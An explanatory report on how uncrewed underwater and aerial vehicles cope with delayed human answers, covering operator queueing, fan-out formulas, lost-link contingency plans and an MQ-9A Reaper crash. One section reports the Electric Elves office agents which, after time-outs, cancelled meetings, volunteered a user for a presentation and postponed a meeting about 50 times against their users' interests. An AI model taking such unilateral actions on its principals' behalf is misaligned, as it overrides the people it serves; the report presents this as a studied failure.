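For example, an agreement might let a UUV go around a fishing net, scan an object again from another angle, or skip part of the search area if a sensor fails. It might forbid the UUV from touching a suspected mine or leaving the area without approval. If the UUV finds something that needs a human decision, it can record the position, search elsewhere and report when contact returns. It should also report every part it skipped, since a crew that believes an unsearched lane is clear may send a ship through it.

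This works because the UUV can do other useful work while it waits, but it works less well if ships are queuing to pass. ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026) reports that uncrewed vessels hunted mines in the Strait of Hormuz this year. In a strait that busy, an unanswered question about one object could hold up traffic for hours.

### What UUVs decide for themselves

In recent research vehicles, the software mostly controls movement within a mission that people have defined. The Brigham Young UUV receives a list of waypoints before it dives and sets its heading, speed and depth to reach them. In missions with several vehicles, a lead vehicle polls the others in turn for their status and moves on if one doesn't reply within four seconds. An operator can follow the mission through an acoustic beacon, but the only command available is to abort it. Because the operator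 cannot yet tell a UUV to take the left route instead of the right one, there would be little point in the vehicle stopping to ask. Durrant and colleagues plan to add commands for surfacing, loitering and following waypoints.

Phung and colleagues' glider can correct its own course. A second onboard computer estimates how currents have pushed the glider and sends new waypoints to the flight computer during the mission. The glider then has one less reason to surface, which matters most under ice.

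In the Italian trial, the lead UUV chose the depth where the pair would go to communicate. After the operator's trigger, it measured the water down to 40 metres, picked the depth where sound travelled slowest, and sent the other UUV an order to move there, repeated every five seconds in case some copies were lost. At about 1 kilometre, the number of packets received rose from 15 to 17 in one test and from 9 to 15 in the other. At the two shorter distances, it fell from 98 to 59 and from 78 to 35, although Cosimo and colleagues describe these differences as negligible. They also warn that the procedure may be impractical in time-critical missions, because changing depth takes time and energy.

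Navies are trying to extend contact under water while they buy larger UUVs. The US Navy plans to fund 16 Orcas, which are 85-foot uncrewed submarines, through fiscal year 2031, according to ExecutiveGov. Shephard Media's *US Navy to develop an undersea networking capability to support UUV operations* reports that the Navy also plans a network that would let submarines and UUVs exchange information beyond point-to-point links. Relaying messages from vehicle to vehicle could let an operator reach a distant UUV, but the messages would still travel at the speed of sound, and each relay would add some delay.

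## How long do human answers take, and why do the waits grow?

Even over a perfect link, a vehicle has to wait for the person at the other end.

### Three sources of wait time

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) divides the time a vehicle spends waiting for a human into three parts.

Interaction wait time begins when the operator turns to a vehicle and ends when the operator sends it a solution. It is very short when a person steers by hand and constantly corrects the vehicle. It can be long when a UAV needs a new mission, because the operator must find out what went wrong and decide what to do before entering any commands.

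Queue wait time arises because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. If two UAVs need help at once, the second waits while the operator works on the first.

The third source is lost situation awareness, when a vehicle needs help and the operator doesn't realise it. This can last from seconds to minutes. It happens to operators who have too much to watch and to those who stop watching closely because they are bored.

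These waits can lengthen each other. If an operator spends five minutes on one UAV, the next one queues for five minutes, and the operator may not notice that another is flying into a threat.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Researchers call this number the fan-out. The original formula comes from work on ground robots. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. The fan-out is then

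$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a UAV can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can help five others before it needs attention again, so the fan-out is six.

This assumes that the operator always turns to the right vehicle at the right moment. Cummings and Mitchell add *WT*, the time lost to queues and to lost situation awareness:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

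Interaction wait time is already part of *IT*. If each UAV in the example also waits 3 minutes, the fan-out falls from six to three.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated UAVs on a mission to destroy air defences. The UAVs flew their planned routes by themselves, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each operator completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

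Three people used each of four displays. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, and the next showed it as a timeline. The third also predicted busy periods and suggested changes to avoid them. The most automated display used management by exception, meaning the computer armed and fired by itself when the rules of engagement allowed it, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

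| Source of the wait | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| Queue | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
| Lost situation awareness | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

Operators' loss of situation awareness caused 63 percent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Typically, an operator forgot to fire on a target and left the UAV circling, or let a UAV fly into a threat area.

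When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, the estimated fan-out fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The smallest drop came under management by exception, where the computer no longer needed permission to arm and fire, but the operator still had to notice when a route needed changing. Operators whose display suggested schedule changes became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed other problems. According to Cummings and Mitchell, these operators were not effectively controlling even their four UAVs.

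The size of the drop depends on strong assumptions. The formula treats the UAVs as identical and independent. It also uses waits measured with four UAVs to estimate how many a person could handle, although the queue would be longer with eight and shorter with two.

The largest wait, from lost awareness, is also the hardest to measure. The software recorded lost awareness when a UAV had a problem and the operator was inactive, so it may have counted someone silently studying the screen as unaware. With only three people per display, one unusual operator could change a result. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the UAVs probably needed help more often than they would in a real strike. Cummings and Mitchell present their estimate as an upper limit and advise caution in applying the numbers elsewhere. Waits reduce the fan-out because of how it is calculated, but the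 67 percent figure comes from one simulation.

### Why the queue grows so fast

Suppose requests reach one operator at random moments and take 2 minutes on average to handle. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long, and the operator answers requests in order of arrival. If *s* is the mean handling time and *ρ* is the share of the time that the operator is busy, the mean wait in the queue is

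$$W_q = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The fraction is the average number of requests that a new one finds ahead of it, including the one in progress. Each of those takes another *s* on average. The chance that a request is still unanswered after a time *t*, counting both the queue and the handling, is

$$P(T > t) = e^{-(1-\rho)t/s}$$

The last column below applies this to the UAV that met an unexpected radar and had 8 minutes to get an answer.

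| Operator busy | Requests per hour | Mean wait in the queue | Still unanswered after 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 2 minutes | 14% |
| 80% | 24 | 8 minutes | 45% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 38 minutes | 82% |

When an operator is busy 80 percent of the time, four or five more requests an hour raise that to 95 percent and make the wait almost five times as long, because little free time is left to catch up. At 100 percent, the queue keeps growing.

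Planning for an operator to be busy almost all the time is therefore risky. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which applies queueing formulas to repair robots in space, recommends a limit of 60 to 70 percent. Its formula for several servers gives a mean wait of 3.6 minutes instead of 8 when two operators take requests from one shared queue and each is busy 80 percent of the time.

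The single-operator formula gives a long-run average. At 95 percent utilization, a queue that starts empty takes more than a day to approach that average, which is longer than most UAV missions. Queue waits also depend on how much handling times vary. If the standard deviation of handling times is 70 percent of their mean, about the ratio for the interaction waits in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, queue waits are about a quarter shorter than the formula gives.

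A bigger problem for a small fleet is that the formula assumes requests keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting, but a UAV that is waiting for an answer usually doesn't send another request. Suppose each UAV works alone for an average of 40 minutes after an answer, then sends its next request. The mean wait in the queue is then 1.3 minutes with 10 UAVs, 5.6 minutes with 20, and 18.5 minutes with 30. The wait grows more slowly than it would under the simple formula, but doubling the fleet from 10 to 20 still more than quadruples it.

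### Which vehicle should the operator help first?

Answering questions in order of arrival can cause large losses. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), on software agents that share one human, gives a better rule for a simple case. If every question takes equally long to answer, and the agents can neither do other work nor find the answer themselves, the human should start with the question for which each minute of delay does the most harm. Suppose three UAVs lose 1, 2 and 6 points for each minute in the queue, and each answer takes 2 minutes. Answering the UAVs from most to least urgent loses 8 points in total, while the reverse order loses 28.

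The rule works if the loss from waiting grows steadily. It can fail if a UAV loses almost nothing for six minutes and then misses its deadline, because that UAV would stay at the back of the queue until it was too late.

People often try to manage too many robots at once. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had to fetch objects from a building and leave within eight minutes. Scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, operators tended to send too many inside and could not get them all out in time. They could have used fewer robots, but only three people did.

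Crandall and colleagues then used a model to calculate which robot the operator should help at each stage, and tested ways of giving operators this advice. They concluded that the advice should guide operators but leave the choice to them, because small changes in the situation could make the model's predictions wrong.

Nehme's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2009), simulated the queue for teams that mix different kinds of vehicle. The model included how operators divide their attention and how aware they are of the situation. Nehme used it to identify design changes that could cut average vehicle waits by 30 percent, and experiments with people confirmed the predicted benefit for some of them. The model also predicted longer waits when handling times varied by more than 40 percent, because one long request delays every vehicle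 behind it.

### Measured response times

In NASA's simulation with one, three and five UAVs, pilots averaged 12 to 15 seconds to respond to audible alerts. Other results from Monk and colleagues show that the same 15 pilots were much slower without an alert to prompt them.

| Average time | 1 UAV | 3 UAVs | 5 UAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| To respond to a yellow traffic alert | 15.7 s | 19.9 s | 19.2 s |
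| To respond to a red traffic alert | 8.6 s | 10.1 s | 11.2 s |
| To send a UAV back on course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| That a UAV kept circling after it had finished its task | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |

When a pilot controlled five UAVs, a UAV that had finished its task circled for another three and a half minutes on average before the pilot sent it on. This extra circling time also varied more between pilots, with a standard deviation (calculated from the reported standard errors) that rose from about 13 seconds with one UAV to 128 seconds with five. The standard deviation of response times to traffic alerts stayed below 3 seconds. Response times measured with an alarm are therefore a poor guide to how long a silent message will go unanswered.

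Pilots still completed more missions with more aircraft, averaging 2.9 with one UAV, 9.3 with three and 12.7 with five, although each UAV completed fewer in the group of five than in the group of three. The pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage alone.

Response times can become more variable even if the typical response doesn't slow down. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, timed how quickly five military helicopter pilots found a named UAV on a map. The median was 0.80 seconds with three UAVs and 0.67 seconds with seven, but the standard deviation rose from 0.23 to 0.71 seconds. The sample was too small for the differences to be statistically significant, and finding a symbol is much easier than making a decision. But if decisions follow the same pattern, a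 designer who looks only at the median will overlook the late answers that cause missed deadlines.

### Experiments with larger fleets

Recent experiments give mixed evidence on how much the number of vehicles matters. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), six pilots from the drone delivery company Wing supervised simulated deliveries, with about 30 drones in the air in one session and an average of 76 in the other, with a peak of 96. Their workload did not differ significantly between the sessions and generally stayed in the normal range. Adams and colleagues write that this debunks the theory that more aircraft make pilots perform worse.

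That conclusion is too broad for six pilots and one type of system. Wing's drones handle most unexpected events by themselves, so their neglect time is long and the formula predicts a high fan-out. Both sessions also contained the same number of planned incidents (encounters with crewed aircraft and one change in the weather), so the pilot had no more of them to handle when the number of drones more than doubled.

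*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) simulated building inspections in which the problems did grow with the fleet, because more drones meant more GPS failures. Six experienced pilots wore mixed-reality headsets and supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. Their awareness of the drones' status, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15. Their workload, on a ten-point scale, rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then 6.3.

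With 15 drones, operators moved towards handling alerts as they came and left the rest to the automation. Each drone inspected an average of 32 points on the buildings, compared with 40 in the smallest fleet. One pilot called 5 drones comfortable but said, "15 I only do in a simulator".

These results are compatible if the operator's workload comes mainly from how often the vehicles need attention. Commercial UAV News reports that a working group on flights with several aircraft reached a related conclusion, identifying communication requirements, not the number of aircraft, as the main source of workload.

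### When every vehicle asks at once

The queue formula assumes that requests arrive independently. But a storm, a jammer or a newly detected air-defence radar can affect every vehicle in the area, so several may send requests within seconds of each other.

Suppose an operator supervises six UAVs, each of which asks one question an hour that takes 2 minutes to answer. The operator is busy only 20 percent of the time, and the formula gives a mean queue wait of half a minute. Then a storm blocks all six routes. If *n* vehicles ask at the same moment, their mean wait in the queue is

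$$\bar{W} = \frac{(n-1)s}{2}$$

For six UAVs that is 5 minutes, ten times the usual wait. The answers arrive after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 minutes, so if every UAV has an 8-minute deadline, the last two answers come too late.

Average workload is therefore a poor guide to the worst waits. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, uses records of single robots to estimate that ten robots sharing one operator would keep that person busy 9 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that these averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long the waits could be.

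Bursts also appear in experiments. In the harder session of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the queueing among operators with the schedule-advice display came from a few large queues late in the mission, when several difficult changes of plan were due at once. In NASA's simulation, when two conflicts occurred at the same time, the delay for the second was 30 seconds, about twice the 15.1 seconds that pilots took when the only conflict involved a UAV they were not looking at. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* used unplanned airspace closures that forced operators to reroute several drones.

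A sudden change in what operators have to watch can itself make them less accurate. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of drone swarms in which one drone vanished, and asked for its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Adding eight made people less accurate than when the swarm stayed the same size, and some participants described feeling panicked. The participants were volunteers recruited online and made no decisions about the drones, so the study shows only that abrupt increases can make monitoring harder.

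The communication link can also cause a burst of requests. If a jammer blocks messages for ten minutes, the requests stored on the vehicles may all reach the operator at once when the link returns. Several UUVs surfacing at the same scheduled time can have the same effect.

Sometimes one answer is enough for the whole fleet. When the weather turned bad in the Wing simulation, the pilot was supposed to pause all deliveries, so the drones did not have to queue for separate answers. But a few pilots still hadn't paused deliveries about two minutes after the weather report changed, probably because they hadn't noticed the change, and this delayed the response for every drone.

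Two of the pilots who tested Xu and colleagues' system suggested grouping drones by building, so that one person could monitor and control each group as a unit. This could shorten a burst considerably if the drones need the same answer. But if a storm blocks six routes and two of the drones are too low on fuel to fly around it, the operator has to find those two before sending a command to the group.

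## Why do plans fixed in advance fail when the wait grows?

When no answer comes, a vehicle usually falls back on a contingency plan written before launch. The planner had to guess how long the wait would last and what the surroundings would look like by then. A plan that works well for a two-minute delay may result in the loss of the aircraft if the delay lasts twenty minutes.

### What the usual plans assume

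| Plan | Assumption about the wait | Assumption about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Hold or hover | An answer will come while there is fuel to use it | The holding place stays safe |
| Climb or move to regain contact | The link will return once the vehicle has moved | The vehicle's position caused the problem, and the way is clear |
| Return home | Waiting longer will not save the mission | Home is where it was, and the route is still safe |
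| Land | The wait is too long to spend in the air | The ground below is flat and empty |
| Surface (UUVs) | Someone will answer before the vehicle drifts too far | There is no ice, ship or enemy above |
| Continue the mission | The vehicle can do without an answer | The original plan is still a good one |

Some designs combine several of these. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), the UAV hovers if it loses an outside service temporarily and returns to base if it loses communication permanently. If it can no longer navigate, it makes an emergency landing, and if even that is unsafe, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. Choosing between hovering and returning to base is difficult because a temporary loss and a permanent one look the same in the first minute.

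The usual workaround for this is a timer. *DesCert* (2022), on designing drone software for certification, describes a small drone that receives a regular "heartbeat" message from its ground station. After 3 seconds without one, the drone flies to a preset meeting point, circles or hovers there, and tries to reconnect for 5 seconds. If that fails, it returns to its launch site.

An indoor drone may do better to go back the way it came. When its video link fails, the Elios 3 inspection drone gives its pilot 5 seconds to object, then flies back along its own path for up to 300 metres until the link returns, according to DroneDJ's *New Elios 3 feature tackles indoor drone signal loss issue* (2023). That path is probably still clear because the drone has just flown it.

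Other drones offer less choice. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (2022) found that return-to-home was the only contingency mode on hardware from DJI, a large drone maker. The pilot must choose the return altitude before take-off, without knowing where the link will fail or which buildings will stand between the drone and home.

### What a large UAV does when its link fails

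Civil aviation has the best-documented plans. When a large UAV loses its command link, it switches to routes, altitudes and speeds that its operators programmed beforehand, according to the *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

*Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, describes what a UAV does when its link deteriorates. The aircraft first waits for a set "decision time", in case the problem passes. A 2020 ICAO paper cited there sets this at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles (56 km) of the departure or arrival airport and 4 minutes elsewhere. The aircraft then declares a lost link by changing its transponder code to 7400, which appears on controllers' screens. It generally stays on its current route for a while so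 that controllers can move other traffic away. It then starts the second part of the plan, which may be to carry on, hold, or divert to another airport. If the link comes back, the pilot and the controller agree on how to return the aircraft to its normal flight plan.

The US guidance document DO-400 details the second part for an arriving aircraft. The UAV flies to the last point a controller cleared it to and completes its standard arrival route if it has already joined one. It then goes to the start of the published landing approach, follows the approach and lands. The document dates from June 2023 and excludes small drones and rotorcraft, according to GlobalSpec's *Standardized Lost C2 Link Procedures for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023). Unmanned Airspace noted that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to consider the document formally before it could become official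 guidance.

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) states that a plan should include at least the route, the places to circle, the altitudes, communication procedures, and points where the aircraft can deliberately end its flight if nobody can recover it. When an aircraft loses its link, controllers look up its plan and keep other traffic out of its way.

None of this helps much if the link works but the pilot is slow. SLCAA's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), Sierra Leone's version of the ICAO standards, counts a link that "introduces too much delay" as interrupted. FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023) adds cases in which the pilot cannot control the aircraft, but neither definition covers a pilot who is still deciding.

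### The hold uses fuel that the next step needs

The UAV that met an unexpected radar had 60 minutes of fuel. It needed 52 to continue the mission: 12 to reach the target, 30 to return, and 10 in reserve. Suppose its plan was to hold for 15 minutes if the operator didn't reply, then continue. After the hold, it would have 45 minutes of fuel, 7 fewer than it needed.

The mistake is easy to miss, because the UAV would reach the target after 27 minutes, inside its 30-minute window. It would then land with 3 minutes of fuel instead of 10. The same hold followed by a flight straight home needs only 35 minutes of fuel, so that plan works. A planner therefore cannot set the length of the hold without knowing what comes after it. If *F* is the fuel at the start of the hold, *f* the fuel for the next step and *r* the reserve, all in minutes, the longest safe hold is

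$$h = F - f - r$$

A fixed plan uses a value of *h* calculated before launch, when *F* and *f* were forecasts. If the UAV burns 5 minutes more than expected on the way out, the longest it can hold before going on falls from 8 minutes to 3.

Wind can change *f* as well. Over a distance *d*, an aircraft that flies at speed *v* through the air, against a headwind *w*, needs

$$t = \frac{d}{v-w}$$

to get home. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second takes three times as long against a headwind of 6.7 metres per second, or 15 mph. Rescue crews in North Carolina met a headwind of that strength in a training exercise, according to DroneDJ's *$26,000 DJI Matrice 210 lost to the ocean during training exercise* (2020). Their drone ran out of battery nearly a mile offshore, and the pilot ditched it in the sea. The link was working and the pilot was in control, so an automatic return would have run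 into the same problem.

### A safe route can go out of date

A planner checks the fallback route against the traffic, weather and threats known at the time. The longer the vehicle waits, the less reliable that check becomes. A mobile missile launcher, for example, can move under the route home while the UAV is holding.

Traffic can also make a route unsuitable. At NASA, Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 cargo UAVs flying into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas among about 4,700 recorded flights from one morning in January 2022. They compared routes that followed the lost-link rules with routes on which the UAV kept to its flight plan, counting how many other aircraft came too close to each UAV. Near the airport, too close meant within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

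The rules made little difference for UAVs arriving from three of the four directions. But a UAV from Shreveport, in the south-east, had to fly over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports, to reach the start of its landing approach. With the 3-mile limit applied to the whole flight, the UAV came too close to a median of 6 aircraft on this route, compared with 5 if it kept to its flight plan and 3 if it detoured around the busy area.

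The recorded aircraft could not react to the UAV, so these figures measure how much work controllers would have but are a poor guide to the number of collisions. They also vary a lot with timing. In the most extreme case, the number of conflicts on the same route could range from none to eight. A plan that works at 8:30 may therefore cause trouble at 9:00, and a UAV that has waited half an hour cannot detect the change from its stored route alone.

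The destination can also be wrong. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) reports that some drones fly to an old take-off point, possibly several states away, because their users launched before the drone had saved the new one. This finding comes from a search of online discussions, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. If no point is saved, return-to-home may do nothing. British police found this when the wind carried off their drone, according to DroneDJ's *UK investigation reveals how police operator 'lost' a $7K Parrot drone* (2021).

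### What silence tells the vehicle

Planners usually choose a time-out to suit a normal delay. Once a delay exceeds the time-out, it is probably not normal, and the average delay is a bad guide to how much longer it will last.

Suppose operators answer 95 percent of requests after 1 minute on average. The other 5 percent meet a broken link, which takes 60 minutes on average to recover. Both times follow an exponential distribution. When the vehicle sends a request, the expected wait is

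$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 60 = 3.95 \text{ minutes}$$

Now imagine 10,000 such requests. At the start, 9,500 are normal and 500 have met a broken link. After 5 minutes, operators have answered almost all the normal ones, and only about 64 are left. Of the 500 with a broken link, about 460 are still waiting. A vehicle that has heard nothing for 5 minutes is in one of these two groups, so the chance that its link is broken is 460 out of 524, or 88 percent. For a silence of *t* minutes, the general formula is

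$$P(\text{broken} \mid t) = \frac{0.05\,e^{-t/60}}{0.95\,e^{-t} + 0.05\,e^{-t/60}}$$

An exponential distribution has no memory. If the link is broken, the expected further wait is 60 minutes however long the vehicle has already waited, and if the request is a normal one, it is still 1 minute. The expected further wait after 5 minutes of silence is therefore

$$0.12 \times 1 + 0.88 \times 60 \approx 53 \text{ minutes}$$

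| Silence so far | Chance that the link is broken | Expected further wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 5% | 4 minutes |
| 1 minute | 12% | 8 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 31 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 88% | 53 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 99% | 60 minutes |

The UAV near the radar can use an answer only in the first 8 minutes. When it sends its request, it has a 96 percent chance of getting one in time. After 5 minutes without an answer, the chance that one will come in the remaining 3 minutes is only 16 percent. A plan to hold for 15 minutes doesn't account for this drop, so the UAV keeps circling.

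A very short time-out doesn't solve the problem. With a limit of 1 minute, the vehicle would give up on 40 percent of its requests, and in most of those cases the operator would have answered about a minute later.

The right time-out also changes with the operator's workload. If a busy period raises the normal answer time from 1 minute to 4, the share of normal requests still unanswered at a 5-minute time-out rises from under 1 percent to 29 percent. After five minutes of silence, the chance of a broken link is then only 14 percent, and the expected further wait is 12 minutes instead of 53. The vehicle usually has no information about the operator's workload, so it can't determine which figures apply.

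These results depend on assumptions about the link. If a broken link recovers after 5 minutes on average instead of 60, the expected further wait after 5 minutes of silence is only about 4 minutes. If the vehicle still receives routine messages from the ground station, it can largely rule out a broken link and go back to expecting an answer within a minute. If the operator checks messages at fixed times, the remaining wait gets shorter as the silence goes on. At 9:50, for example, a UUV whose operator listens every hour on the hour has at most 10 minutes left to wait.

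### An office that tried waiting and time-outs

Around 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California tested both rules on themselves in an office system called Electric Elves. Each person had a software agent, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*). Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask the user first.

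The first version of Friday asked the user and waited indefinitely for a reply. If a user was late and didn't reply, colleagues sat in the meeting room without knowing whether to start. The team then added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday decided by itself. This worked better, but led to what Scerri and colleagues call "dramatic failures" when the system ran around the clock.

In one failure, a time-out forced a decision and Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. After another time-out, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another person's Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It correctly applied a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else. In a fourth failure, a Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had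 generalized too much from a few examples. Scerri and colleagues do not mention a time-out in that case.

They concluded that the time-out returned the decision to an agent that was often unable to make it well. Friday had asked because the user had better information, and after five minutes without a reply it still had no new information. It could have chosen something less disruptive and easier to undo, such as moving the research meeting back to give the user more time. It also needed to plan ahead, because one long postponement would have been far less annoying than 50 short ones. The team then developed a theory of how to plan such sequences of actions.

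Vehicles can make the same basic mistake. A UAV that asks a human whether a shape is a person, waits five minutes and then decides for itself is no better at recognizing people than when it asked. Its default action can also do much more harm than a cancelled meeting. The FAA's 2016 notice requires a UAV to end its flight if nobody can restore the link. Ending the flight may be acceptable at a planned point over empty ground, but after a long hold the aircraft may not have enough fuel to get there. A drone that stops its engines and opens a parachute over a city lands wherever the wind carries it.

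Repeated postponements are also more dangerous in the air. Almost 50 five-minute delays added up to about four hours and wasted people's time, but the meeting could still happen. If the UAV near the radar extends its hold by 2 minutes at a time, each extension seems as minor as the last, but the fifth takes it past minute 8, after which it can no longer complete the mission within its fuel rules. An unreliable link can have the same effect if every brief reconnection restarts the timer. *DesCert* limits this by counting strikes. After three, the drone treats the link as unreliable and returns to launch.

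Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Friday's worst decisions came partly from rules it had learned from too few examples, whereas engineers usually choose a vehicle's default action and can test it. An office can also rebook a cancelled meeting. Scerri and colleagues list striking failures but don't say how many time-outs ended well, so the deployment shows how a time-out can go wrong but not how often.

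### When several vehicles fall back at once

A plan that is safe for one vehicle can be dangerous when several follow it at once. If a storm or a jammer cuts off six UAVs at the same moment and all have the same time-out, they all start for home together. Small drones with the same return altitude and landing site then converge on one point.

Large UAVs have a similar problem. All the lost-link routes in NASA's simulation passed through a single point about 43 nautical miles (80 km) from the airport, because the only approach judged suitable for landing without a pilot on board began there. Aircraft at that distance must stay 5 nautical miles apart, so two UAVs flying the same path at 150 knots and the same altitude are too close if they reach the point less than 2 minutes apart. The simulation counted only conflicts with recorded traffic, so it did not test this case.

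Onboard detect-and-avoid equipment might keep the UAVs apart, but a UAV that dodges another also leaves the path controllers expect. Even one such aircraft is hard to manage near a runway. *UAS in the Airspace* (2022) lists as an open problem how to guide the other arriving aircraft when one loses its link on final approach.

### Why aviation still uses fixed plans

Controllers cannot give instructions to a UAV that has lost its link, so they have to move the other aircraft instead. To do that, they need to know where the UAV will go, and they can predict this if it follows a fixed plan.

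Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, measured how much notice controllers need. In an FAA simulation of airspace away from airports, controllers learned the UAV's lost-link route either 1 or 4 minutes after code 7400 appeared, and the UAV turned off its original route 2 or 4 minutes after that. The controllers could accept a 4-minute wait for the route, though they preferred 1 minute. They wanted at least 4 minutes between learning the route and the turn. With only 2 minutes, many had not entered the new route into their system when the UAV began to turn. Thompson and colleagues recommend that controllers get the route within 2 minutes and that the UAV then fly straight on for at least 4 more minutes.

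Familiar routes also help. In another simulation, of the airspace around airports, the FAA adapted published instrument procedures for use as lost-link plans. Controllers already use these procedures for other flights, and participants rated the adapted plans as effective.

Fixed plans are also easier to test. NASA could find the problem with the Shreveport route because the rules specified exactly where the UAV would fly. Engineers can check such a route against terrain, fuel and past traffic before anyone uses it. If a UAV calculates a new route in flight, engineers have to test the method it uses, and a rare combination of wind, fuel and traffic may still produce a route that nobody has checked.

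Even a fixed plan isn't perfectly predictable. Detect-and-avoid equipment stays active after the link fails, so a UAV may automatically turn away from a military jet sent to intercept it (Diotalevi, 2026, *Report of the IFATCA Representative*). Diotalevi represents IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, on the ICAO panel that writes the rules for these aircraft. The panel approved its last set of proposed standards in March 2026, but ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended delaying the main operating rules until November 2030.

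Predictability also takes time. Away from airports, a UAV that follows the proposed ICAO decision time waits 4 minutes before it declares a lost link. If controllers then take 2 minutes to get the route and need 4 more to clear it, the UAV flies straight on for 10 minutes before its first turn. That delay is reasonable in airspace full of passenger jets, provided planners have set aside fuel for it. The UAV near the radar has only 8 minutes to spare, and a UUV under the ice has no other traffic to warn.

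## What do accidents with silent vehicles show?

Accident investigations show how contingency plans work outside a simulator. When a vehicle falls silent and gets into trouble, there are broadly three explanations. It may have failed to carry out its plan, for example because of a software fault. It may have carried out a plan that did not fit the situation. Or something else, such as an engine failure, may have destroyed it, so that the plan made little difference. Each calls for a different remedy. More reliable software addresses the first problem but not the second, which requires better planning.

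### A Reaper with an old plan

The clearest example of a plan that did not fit comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* on the loss of an MQ-9A Reaper, a large surveillance and strike UAV, on 6 May 2017. Two crews shared the flight. One controlled the aircraft by satellite during its mission, and the other, based near the airfield, used direct radio to land it. Each crew had its own "emergency mission", the Air Force's name for the route an aircraft follows after it loses its link.

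| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:03 | The satellite crew hands the aircraft over to the landing crew. |
| 20:05 | The pilot sends the landing crew's plan, but the aircraft never receives it. He then switches off the aircraft's satellite modem. |
| 20:13 | He changes the altitude in the plan but does not send it again. |
| 20:21 | He changes the plan's starting point to waypoint one and tells the crew that the plan is "good". |
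| 20:25 | Interference from another MQ-9A on the ground blocks the aircraft's signal. |
| 20:26 | The crew switches off its own signal, which starts the emergency mission. |
| 22:38 | The aircraft runs out of fuel and crashes. |

The interference blocked only the signal from the aircraft to the ground, so the crew could no longer see what the aircraft was doing. They followed the standard procedure and stopped transmitting, because an MQ-9A starts its emergency mission only when it no longer receives commands. They expected it to fly the route they had prepared, but it climbed and flew away from the airfield.

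The aircraft was following the last plan it had received, which came from the satellite crew. That plan suited a link failure over the mission area. It led back to the airfield through a series of waypoints and kept the direct-radio transmitters off until the last few. On the way home, the satellite crew had occasionally moved the starting point forward but had not deleted the waypoints the aircraft had already passed. Waypoint one was still far back in the mission area, and the aircraft headed there with its transmitters off. It did not have enough fuel to fly the whole route and return.

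The landing crew tried other antenna settings, pointed the antenna by hand and sent commands blind. Another crew tried to reach the aircraft from a second ground station. They then asked whether a satellite crew could take over, but the pilot had switched off the satellite modem, and only a command by direct radio could turn it on again. Radar and the camera of another MQ-9A tracked the aircraft as it flew away. It crashed 2 hours and 13 minutes after the crew lost its signal. Nobody was hurt, and the loss was about $10.3 million.

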